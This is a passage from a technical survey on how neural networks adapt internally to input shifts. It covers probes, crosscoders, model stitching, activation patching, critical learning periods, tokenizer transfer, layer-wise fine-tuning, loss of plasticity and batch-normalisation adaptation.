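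Similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs in real networks either. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that models' representations of ImageNet photographs were more similar, on global measures, where their predictions disagreed than where they agreed. Training for a high similarity score didn't help in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*. It raised CKA within batches, but as the researchers gave this goal more weight, agreement on held-out data fell slightly, from 0.153 to 0.135.

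### Frozen and fresh probes

Probes test for particular information instead of overall similarity. In the example, a probe for *a* fitted to the original network reads the first hidden unit. If researchers keep this probe frozen, it still receives *a* in the restored network, so its output has a correlation of 1 with the correct value. In the network with the changed readout, it receives *b*, which is uncorrelated with *a* over the four items. In the reorganised network, it receives *a* + *b*. Over the four items, the products of *a* and *a* + *b* add up to 2, the squares of *a* add up to 2, and the squares of *a* + *b* add up to 4, so the correlation is 2/√(2 × 4), or about 0.71.

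A probe fitted after adaptation succeeds every time. It reads the second unit if only the readout changed, and subtracts the second unit from the first if the representation was reorganised.

| Compared with the original network before the swap | Restored | Changed readout | Reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, no rotation | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Squared distance after best rotation | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |
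| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Frozen probe for *a*, correlation | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fresh probe for *a*, correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The frozen probe shows whether the information is where it used to be, and the fresh probe shows whether the layer still contains it in a simple form. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting by the drop in a fresh linear probe's accuracy on the old task, because rearranging the units that feed an old output layer can make that layer fail even though no information is lost. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on ImageNet and then in turn on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Its ImageNet accuracy fell heavily with the old output layer but much less with a fresh probe.

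A fresh probe fitted after adaptation can't show that adaptation supplied the information. In the example, the probe would have been perfect before adaptation too, since swapping two numbers loses no information. Researchers therefore need to fit another fresh probe to the unadapted network's activity on the altered inputs. A second check is the control task, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which each word gets an arbitrary label and a probe is trained to predict it. If a probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on the real ones, it may be learning the task itself, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

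A frozen probe's accuracy alone can exaggerate the change. If adaptation adds a constant to all the activity, examples can cross the probe's threshold even though the probe still ranks them correctly. A single probe may also succeed on a representation that has changed in other respects. In the network from the theory section that produces (1.5, 4) for the item (3, 1), the first hidden unit is half of *a*, so the output of a frozen probe for *a* would still correlate perfectly with *a*. A frozen probe for *b* would read the second unit, which is now *a* + *b* and has a correlation of only 0.71 with *b*.

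### Feature dictionaries and crosscoders

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder does this for two networks at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a language model before and after its makers trained it for conversation. With *o* for the original model and *c* for the chat model, the crosscoder approximates their activity as

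*h*ᵒ ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼᵒ + *b*ᵒ and *h*ᶜ ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼᶜ + *b*ᶜ.

Each feature has the same strength *f*ⱼ in both models, but each model has its own direction *d*ⱼ for that feature and its own constant *b*. If a feature's direction has zero length in the original model, the usual interpretation is that fine-tuning created the feature.

Minder and colleagues found two ways this interpretation can be wrong. Training normally includes a penalty, *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼᵒ‖ + ‖*d*ⱼᶜ‖), that keeps the number of active features small. If a feature is present but weaker in the original model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, which they call Complete Shrinkage. In Latent Decoupling, the original model has the same concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it from a different combination of features, so the concept looks new even though only its dictionary entry is new.

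Their test, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the original model's activity, and divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is really new and near 1 if both models share it equally. To tell the two errors apart, they repeat the test on two parts of the activity. Shrunken features show up in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupled features show up in the part that it did reconstruct.

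They applied this to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The standard crosscoder had classified 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but many were artefacts of one kind or the other. To correct this, they used a different training rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. The features classified as chat-specific under this rule showed almost no sign of either error.

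Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder learns shared features more readily, because these help to reconstruct both models. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data where the true features were known, this recovered more of the features that only one model had, but generally also produced more false positives. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that standard crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, miss the small changes that fine-tuning on a narrow topic produces. They added a training term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models' activity. If a crosscoder finds no new features, it may therefore have missed them.

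For an input shift, researchers could give the original network each original item and the adapted network its altered version. They would then need to compare each feature's direction in the two networks, as well as its length. If a crosscoder learned one feature for positive values of *a* in the swapped-input example, that feature's direction would be (1, 0) in the original network and (0, 1) in the network with the changed readout. Both directions have length 1, so the usual test would count the feature as shared, although the old readout would decode it as *b*.

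### Model stitching

Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination works. Only a small layer between them, the stitch, is trained, and it usually multiplies the activity by a matrix and adds a constant. Stitching the adapted network's first layer to the original readout would succeed for all three repairs, because a matrix can undo a swap or a shear. Stitching is therefore closer to a fresh probe than to a frozen one.

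Researchers often train the stitch on the task, which gives it too much freedom. Balogh and Jelasity used such stitches to find the layer most similar to a given layer in the same network, where the right answer is always the layer itself. The stitches identified it only 64% of the time on ResNet-18 and 24% on the vision transformer. The stitch probably learns to produce unnatural activity that happens to make the later layers give correct outputs. Stitches fitted without labels to reproduce the activity those layers normally receive found the right layer every time.

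Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they rely on different features. They stitched a network trained to classify plain patches of colour into one that classified grey handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. When they trained and tested the stitch on coloured patches without digits, with each colour standing for one class, the combined network reached 100% accuracy. Clusters of random noise, one for each class, also worked. A stitch can succeed as long as the classes are separate, because it can then relabel them for the later layers.

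Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a stitch can discard information but can't create any, so a detailed representation may replace a simpler one but not the reverse. Braun and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The fit depended more on how much irrelevant information the first network kept than on whether the two computed the same function.

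Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. They start with noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly like a given photograph, then train the stitch on the resulting images with the second network's responses to them as the target. If the second network responds to cues that don't affect the first, it will represent these images differently from the matching photographs, and the stitch will do badly on real photographs. By this test, networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs are less similar to ordinary ones than earlier stitching studies suggested.

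### Information that a network contains but does not use

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. Suppose the swapped-input network had a third hidden unit that copied *a* but had an outgoing weight of zero. A probe could read *a* from it perfectly, yet deleting the unit would not change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in larger networks, such information may be left over from earlier processing. So after a network adapts, even a frozen probe can succeed by reading a remnant of the old representation while the new readout uses something else.

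Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out what its output depends on. In activation patching, they run the network on one input and save its activity, then run it on a second input and replace part of its activity with the saved values. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, it depends on the part they replaced.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches that contained shapes. But when the researchers copied the activity for one shape from the model's run on a two-shape image into its run on an image with only that shape, the answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, probes on the same patches were more than 90% accurate, but patching there had no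 effect. The model takes its answer from a summary token. Probes on this token were accurate by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

Patching is limited too, because it shows that some activity matters but not what the activity represents. Huang and Chang patched the activity for three shapes from a four-shape image into a one-shape image to restore the count of four. They never got the full count, so although the activity influenced the count, it didn't contain a reliable copy of that number.

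Ablation removes activity instead of replacing it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses Gemma 2 9B's activity to detect whether a statement is true, when the model was told to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activity into features, then ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. They then subtracted selected features from the activity *h*, leaving *h* − Σ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, and ran the rest of the model.

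Removing 16 features that were on both lists reversed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features on the probe's list alone and 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the reversals weren't a sign that it had broken down. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12.2% reversed for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but how closely a feature matched the probe's direction was a poor guide to its influence. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in another model, Qwen3 14B, where a linear method could often recover a word's category but the directions it identified only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

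### A minimum set of measurements

The most informative test swaps parts between the two networks without a trained stitching layer to connect them. Fine-tuning normally keeps every layer the same size, so the early layers of one network can feed directly into the later layers of the other. The table shows the results of this swap for the item (3, 1), whose correct answer is 7.

| Combination | Restored | Changed readout | Reorganised |
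|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted first layer, original readout | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Original first layer, adapted readout | 5 | 7 | −1 |

If the representation was restored, only the first combination works. If only the readout changed, only the second works, and if the representation was reorganised, neither does. Real results will be less clear-cut, partly because of drift, so researchers should run the same exchanges with the control copy. A network that adapts within a prompt has only one set of weights, so the nearest equivalent is to patch activity between a run with worked examples and one without.

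The exchange alone can't establish full restoration, because the network that produces (1.5, 4) would pass without being fully restored. The unrotated distance between matched pairs would detect the remaining difference, and so would frozen probes for several quantities, including some that the task doesn't need. Fitting fresh probes both before and after adaptation shows whether the shift made information harder to read and whether adaptation reversed this. Patching between different items within the adapted network tests whether the network uses the information the probes find.

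The result also depends on where the network is divided. Suppose adaptation changed only layers 4 to 6 of a twelve-layer network and brought the activity after layer 6 back to normal. Dividing the network after layer 3 would show a changed readout, while dividing it after layer 6 would show a restored representation. If it were divided after layer 4 or 5, neither exchange would normally work, so repeating the test at every layer would show where the repair begins and ends.

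## Experiments that alter the input in a known way and retrain the network

Most retraining experiments report accuracy rather than internal activity, but they can still narrow down which repairs a network makes. If researchers know exactly how they altered the inputs, they can compare what training achieves with the best possible repair. If they also freeze part of the network, any recovery must come from the rest.

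### Starting on altered images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, first trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every image altered, then switched to normal images for another 160 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). They blurred images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail.

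If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only sharp images, and its final error was up to three times as high. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels in the first phase caused no lasting loss. Replacing the images with random noise did some harm, but less than blur. The researchers think blur does more harm because the network learns from it that images have no fine structure, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

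The damage also depended on when the images were blurred. In runs that blurred them for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training, the damage was greatest around epoch 30 and small or absent later. It was also greater in deeper networks.

The number of layers that have to change evidently doesn't determine how hard recovery is. To undo a vertical flip exactly, a network has to flip the kernels in almost every convolutional layer. But a network trained on upside-down photographs has already learned to detect fine edges and textures, which upright photographs also contain. A network trained on blurred photographs has had no fine detail to learn from, so it needs new features when the blur is removed.

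Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could undo the damage from early blur. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and found the same kind of damage under the original training schedule. But resetting the learning rate to its starting value at the switch to normal images almost eliminated the damage.

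The original schedule cut the learning rate by 3% per epoch. After 60 epochs of blur, the rate was down to 16% of its starting value, so the network began training on sharp images with much smaller updates than a new network would make. Achille and colleagues also found lasting damage with a constant learning rate, but they set it to 0.001, a fiftieth of their main experiment's starting rate. Their control shows that the decay wasn't necessary for the damage, but the updates may still have been too small for the network to recover fully. In Pawlak's tests, a higher rate after the switch led to better final accuracy.

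Pawlak also corrupted only some of the classes in the first phase. Changing the learning rate helped less in this case, and the final networks often confused the previously corrupted classes with those that had always been clean, even when overall accuracy was high. Average accuracy over all classes can therefore hide an incomplete recovery.

### What early training leaves behind

To see which layers a network relied on, Achille and colleagues used the Fisher information of its weights. If a small change *δw* to the weights greatly changes the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, those weights matter to its output. The size of the change in the probabilities is roughly proportional to *δw*ᵀ*Fδw*, where *F* is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is too large to compute in full, so they used the sum of its diagonal entries,

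tr(*F*) = E‖∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)‖².

Here *x* is an image, *y* is a label drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, and ∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*) gives the rate at which that label's log probability changes with each weight. E is the average over images and labels. Summing over only one layer's weights gives that layer's value.

In normal training, the total rose quickly at first and then fell, while accuracy was still improving slowly. The network was most vulnerable to blur around the time the total peaked. The middle layers had the largest share of the total. In a network that saw blurred images for 100 epochs, the highest layers had the largest share instead, and this hardly changed once the images were sharp. If the blur ended earlier, part of the share moved back to the middle layers.

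Early input flips didn't change how the Fisher information was spread across the layers. This would happen if the network recovered by exactly flipping its kernels, because that only moves the weights, and their sensitivities, to new positions. But the layer totals might look much the same if the network kept its old kernels and changed how later layers combine them. Fisher information measures how much the output depends on each layer's weights, not what the layer represents.

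Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, measured the representation more directly. They fed the left and right halves of each CIFAR-10 image into separate pathways that merged at a later layer. They first trained the network with the right half blurred, then for another 180 epochs with both halves sharp.

To find out which half a unit responded to, they held one half fixed, substituted many different versions of the other, and measured how much the unit's activity varied. If *V*_L is the variance from changing the left half and *V*_R the variance from changing the right, the unit's relative source variance is

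(*V*_L − *V*_R) / (*V*_L + *V*_R).

The score is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. A unit that computed 2*l* + *r*, where *l* and *r* have equal variance, would score (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

Without early blur, the units just before the final classifier responded about equally to both halves. After a long enough period of blur, they responded only to the left half, even though the right half had been sharp for 180 epochs. Accuracy fell much less, because the left half of a photograph is often enough to recognise what it shows. The outputs largely recovered, while the representation stayed very different from a normally trained network's. Pawlak's results raise the possibility that a higher learning rate would bring the right half back into use, but he measured only accuracy.

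The network could compensate because its task didn't require both inputs. Kleinman and colleagues also trained a transformer to recognise actions from two video frames, which at first came from unrelated videos. Recognising an action often depends on the motion between frames, and the early mismatch reduced final accuracy by up to 20%. A network that learned to fill in missing patches of both frames before learning to name actions was much less affected.

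### Changing the word order or the vocabulary

In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) ran controlled experiments that changed one property of English at a time. They took RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and fine-tuned it on altered versions of GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. In some runs, they first trained it further on filling in missing words, using 15 million tokens of the altered English, about 0.45% of the amount of text in RoBERTa's original training data.

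Some alterations changed the word order, for example by reversing each sentence or by arranging its phrases as French or Japanese would. Others kept the text unchanged but either shuffled the rows of the embedding table, so that each token received another token's list of numbers, or reset the table to random values. A third group reset the embedding table and replaced the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The table below shows the average of the nine scores, each of which has a maximum of 1.

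| Change to the input | Fine-tuning only | With 15 million extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| French phrase order | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Japanese phrase order | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Reversed sentences | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random word order | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Embeddings shuffled or reset, with or without a new tokenizer | 0.48–0.64 | 0.65–0.67 |

RoBERTa recovered almost completely from realistic changes in word order but not from changes to its embeddings. The difference was largest on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. With the extra training, it scored 0.59 on normal English, 0.45 on French phrase order and 0.47 on Japanese, but no more than 0.06 after any change to the embeddings. Two other models, DeBERTa and XLM-R, showed the same overall pattern.

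The model recovered better from random word order than from a shuffled embedding table, even though only the shuffled table can be repaired exactly. The existence of an exact repair therefore doesn't determine how easily a network recovers.

One likely reason is that training adjusts each token's row gradually, using the contexts in which the token appears, and can't swap two rows directly. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each appears about 300 times on average in 15 million tokens of text, and rare ones appear far less often. The later layers are also changing, and may start to adapt to embeddings that are still wrong.

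Models may recover well from changes in word order partly because of the tasks used to test them. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa from scratch on sentences with their words shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal text. Its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points lower than that of a model trained on normal sentences throughout. Either the tasks depend little on word order, or the model learned what it needed about word order during fine-tuning.

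Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, tested the same models on harder tasks. The model trained on shuffled text was 8.1 points behind on average on tasks that depend more on context. One task has sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where working out who "he" is requires knowing who did the explaining. Fine-tuning on normal text didn't make up for what the model had failed to learn from shuffled text.

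They also found that the shuffled model had learned something about word order. A simple probe on its activity correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model with no position information. This was partly because Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of each word stayed in order.

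*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports a difference that this probe wouldn't reveal. Probes for grammatical relations did much worse on the shuffled model, and the order of difficulty changed. Fixed expressions such as "up to" were among the easiest relations to detect in a normal model and among the hardest in the shuffled one. Both sets of probes were run on the model before fine-tuning, so they show that it started with a different representation, but not whether fine-tuning changed it.

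### Relearning only the embeddings

The experiments in *Oolong* let every layer change. If researchers instead freeze the body of a language model and train only its embeddings, the model can recover only through changes to its input embeddings, or to its output scores if these use the same table. One practical case is replacing a tokenizer, which turns the same text into a different sequence of tokens.

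In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) retrained an 8-billion-parameter model after expanding its tokenizer, which had split text in Hindi, Thai and several other languages into too many pieces. They roughly doubled the vocabulary, from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000, and kept almost all the old tokens. Each new token stood for a sequence of old ones, so they set its initial embedding to the average of the embeddings in that sequence.

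The switch lowered the model's average benchmark score by 5.8 points. Training only the new rows on 600 billion tokens recovered 4.8 of those points. The researchers then trained the whole model on another 400 billion tokens, after which it matched or exceeded its original score.

The model recovered much better than in *Oolong*, but the conditions were also much easier. The new rows of the embedding table had sensible starting values, about half the table was intact, and there was 40,000 times as much text. The result shows that new embeddings can recover most of the performance without any change to the body. It is harder to tell whether the body had to change to recover the last point, because the second stage also added a lot of new text. Since this model uses a single table for input and output, even the first stage changed part of the readout.

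When Smith and colleagues trained the whole model at once, parts that already worked got worse. They also had to freeze the old tokens' rows in the first stage, because those rows drifted harmfully while the body couldn't adjust.

Restoring the old internal activity can also be the explicit goal of training. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, run the original model with its old tokenizer and a copy with the new one on the same text. They divide the text at points where both tokenizers have a boundary, so that the segments match even when the tokens don't. In its simplest form, their training objective is

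(1/*m*) Σ *L*(*o*ᵢ, *o*′ᵢ),

where *m* is the number of segments, *o*ᵢ and *o*′ᵢ are the outputs of an attention layer at the end of segment *i* in the two models, and *L* measures how far apart they are. Only the embeddings of the new tokens can change.

In tests on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, this method recovered a large part of the original performance within a few hours of GPU time. Matching a layer about a quarter to a third of the way through the model worked well, and matching the final layers worked slightly less well. A small gap usually remained, mostly on text-generation tasks, and closing it required further training of the usual kind. *Token Distillation* (2025) uses a similar method, training each new token's embedding so that the model's later activity matches the activity the old token sequence produced.

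These methods show that a frozen body can reuse much of what it learned if the embeddings bring its activity close to the original. Ordinary training does not aim to match that activity, so its success is weaker evidence that the activity has been restored. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports earlier findings that replacing a tokenizer or changing it substantially takes extensive further training, and that larger vocabulary additions take longer.

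### Which layers can make the repair?

Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on one dataset, then fine-tuned only one block of its layers on a small labelled set of shifted images. They repeated this for each block and compared the results with fine-tuning all the weights.

| Dataset and shift | Before tuning | All weights | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: corrupted photographs | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8%, first block |
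| ImageNet-C: corrupted photographs | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6%, first block |
| Living-17: new kinds of animal within each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2%, a middle block |
| Entity-30: new kinds of object within each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2%, a middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip: reversed labels | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8%, last layer |

Tuning worked best near the input when the pixels changed, in the middle of the network when the classes contained new subtypes, and at the output when the labels changed. On every dataset, tuning one part did at least slightly better than tuning the whole network.

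The pattern also appeared in a vision transformer. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the images differ in lighting and colour. Tuning only the embedding layer, which turns patches of pixels into lists of numbers, gave 95.6% accuracy on a new hospital's images, compared with 92.3% for tuning all the weights and 87.5% for tuning the last three layers. On satellite photographs of buildings from different regions and years, tuning the last three layers worked best, with 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all the weights and 36.0% for the embedding layer. With another training method, AdamW, the differences were smaller but mostly in the same direction.

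These results depend on having few labelled examples. Tuning fewer weights reduces the risk of fitting accidental details in a small dataset. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the dataset grew.

Lee and colleagues also tested a method that adapts the network without labels by making its predictions more confident (a later section explains this approach). When they reset the weights after each CIFAR-10-C image, tuning all the weights worked best, raising accuracy from 67.8% to 71.7%, while tuning only the first layer raised it to 69.0%. When they let the changes accumulate, tuning the first layer gave 75.4% and tuning all the weights gave only 69.7%. Tuning only the last layer made no difference.

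When changes were allowed to accumulate in every layer, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 46.5% to 1.8%, whereas tuning only the first block raised it to 49.0%. There were no labels to correct errors during tuning, and freezing the other layers evidently limited the damage. Tuning only the first block may therefore have worked as much because the other layers stayed fixed as because the first block adapted to the shift.

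### Why retraining only the readout can fail

Lee and colleagues proved that if an input shift is a reversible linear transformation, retraining the first layer of a two-layer network can always remove the error, but retraining only the last layer sometimes can't. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and the correct answer for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 is the input itself. If the shift reverses their signs, the unit receives −1, −2 and −3 and outputs zero each time, so the last layer can't produce three different answers. Reversing the sign of the first-layer weight restores the correct answers.

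Retraining the last layer alone can still help with some input shifts. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 86.2% to 90.1%.

Their main theorem is that tuning every layer can do worse than tuning only the first, even though it allows every repair that first-layer tuning does. This can happen when the new data contain a kind of input absent from the original data and there are few examples to learn from.

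For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit computes *v*(*pa* + *qc*) from the inputs *a* and *c*, with *v* = *p* = 1. In the original data *c* was always zero, so training never adjusted *q*, which stayed at its random starting value of 0.5. In the new data the correct answer is *a* + *c*, but the only fine-tuning example has *a* = 0 and *c* = 1, with the answer 1.

Tuning only the first layer raises *q* to 1 and leaves *p* unchanged, so the network gives the correct output for every input. Training both layers in very small steps ends with *v* ≈ 1.20 and *q* ≈ 0.83, which again gives an output of 1 for the example. But the larger *v* also multiplies *a*, so the network now gives 1.20 for *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, an input it used to get right.

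The theorem shows that there are cases where, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, first-layer tuning ends with no error on the new data while full tuning has some error at every point in training. It applies to linear networks and doesn't establish how common such cases are. It also doesn't directly model photographs with added noise, which disturbs familiar inputs rather than introducing a new input direction.

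### What a successful repair says about its location

The layer that repairs a network best may not be the layer where the problem lies. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so they knew where the damage was. They then tuned each part in turn on normal images.

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
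|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When one of the three blocks was damaged, tuning that block worked best. But when the noise was in the last layer, tuning the third block worked as well as tuning the last layer (92.0% against 91.8%). The third block had learned to produce activity that suited the damaged readout. So one part of a network can fully compensate for a fault in another, and the resulting representation has to differ from the original for the still-damaged readout to work.

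Tuning one block shows that changes there are enough for recovery, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer, recovers through changes in the same block. In the theory section's swapped-input example, the first layer could have undone the swap completely, yet training both layers reorganised the representation.

Some recent methods freeze all the original weights and train small added modules instead. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) applied such a method to networks that approximate physical simulations. When the shapes being simulated changed, modules with 5% as many parameters as the network gave an error of 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 from tuning the whole network. These modules can alter the activity wherever they are attached, so the representation can change even though the original weights are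 frozen. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) varies the size of the module across regions of robot-control models, and gives some regions none. It tests shifts such as altered camera images and reworded instructions, all with the task unchanged.

### Where ordinary fine-tuning makes its changes

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much activity changed at seven depths in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models. Billa gave each model the same 290 texts before and after fine-tuning and compared the activity using Procrustes distance and CKA. In 189 of the 190 runs with standard training methods, the change increased towards the output. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

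Part of this pattern may arise because layers near the output often receive larger updates. To control for this, Billa changed every layer's weights by the same proportion at each step. Depending on the architecture and the training objective, the pattern persisted, became steeper, disappeared or reversed. Changes in early layers also pass through to later ones, so a large change in a late layer's activity may originate earlier in the network.

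*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the weights of a language model's late layers most, while the early layers behaved almost as if they were frozen.

Neither study altered the inputs in a controlled way, and Billa's runs changed the training goal instead. The two studies show that fine-tuning often changes late layers most, but a strong disturbance of the input might shift more of the change to early layers. Lee and colleagues found some sign of this in their noise test. They divided the size of each layer's gradient (the direction and strength of the change that training would make) by the size of its weights, and the ratio was higher in the damaged block than elsewhere.

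Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on images in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned all the weights of a vision transformer on 10,000 blurred ImageNet photographs. In the best case, accuracy on new blurred photographs rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, with little or no change on clean ones. Training on blur didn't help with noise, nor did training on noise help with blur.

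To compare the representations, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the second-to-last transformer layer. They gave each model a clean photograph and its blurred version and calculated the cosine similarity between the features of matching patches. The distribution of similarities was almost the same after fine-tuning as before. The similarities should have risen if fine-tuning had made this layer represent blurred photographs more like clean ones.

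When Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the summary token at each layer, the correct class appeared at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Fine-tuning also changed the model's attention to different patches. One way to reconcile these findings is that the summary token learned to draw on the blurred patches differently, while the patches themselves stayed as disturbed as before.

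The evidence for this is only suggestive, because sparse features can miss part of the activity and the study didn't directly compare the tuned model's activity with the original's. Applying a frozen probe to the summary token and swapping layers between the two models would be stronger tests.

*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) trained only the parameters that rescale and offset the activity between layers. The paper argues that how much these parameters change tracks the size of the shift in the data, which would make it a rough measure of how much adaptation the shift requires. Because all other weights were frozen, this experiment too leaves open how the same network would change if all its weights were trained.

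### When a network loses the ability to adapt

Sometimes a network fails to recover mainly because it has become worse at learning in general, rather than because of the particular input shift. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. A network may become unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but do worse than a new network on unseen examples. Most of the evidence for loss of plasticity comes from experiments in which the data change abruptly from one task to the next.

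This kind of loss can also occur without altered inputs. Pawlak trained a network on 1,000 normal CIFAR-10 images before giving it the full set of 50,000, and it ended up less accurate than a network trained on the full set from the start. The loss was larger than in his experiments with corrupted images, but resetting the learning rate removed it completely.

Language models also lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on a series of languages and measured how well they could still learn Vietnamese, which was not in the series. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning it. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The decline also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed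 the same throughout training, so changes in the data can't be the only cause. The largest model tested is far smaller than current commercial ones.

If a network recovers from one input shift but not from a fifth, the fifth shift may be harder to repair, or the network may have become less able to adapt. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a control network trained for just as long on unaltered inputs before the same final shift.

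## Test-time adaptation: what changes inside as accuracy returns

Test-time methods have no labels with which to measure error, so they adjust quantities that can be measured without labels, such as a unit's average activity or the confidence of a prediction, to try to improve accuracy.

Many of these methods leave the network's last layer unchanged, so a changed readout can't explain the recovery. The representation entering that layer must have changed, though perhaps only enough to fall on the right side of the old class boundaries.

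### Re-estimating the average activity

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activity within a standard range. They work on one channel at a time, a channel being the responses of one kernel across the image. For each channel, the layer computes

*x̄* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* and *x*′ = *γx̄* + *β*,

where *x* is the incoming activity, *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation, and *γ* and *β* are a scale and an offset learned in training. A deployed network normally uses the values of *μ* and *σ* stored from its training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of test images, and leaves all the learned weights as they are.

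For some shifts, this restores the representation exactly. Suppose a corruption turns a channel's activity *x* into *ax* + *b* for every image, with *a* positive. The mean becomes *aμ* + *b* and the standard deviation *aσ*, so the layer computes

(*ax* + *b* − *aμ* − *b*)/*aσ* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*,

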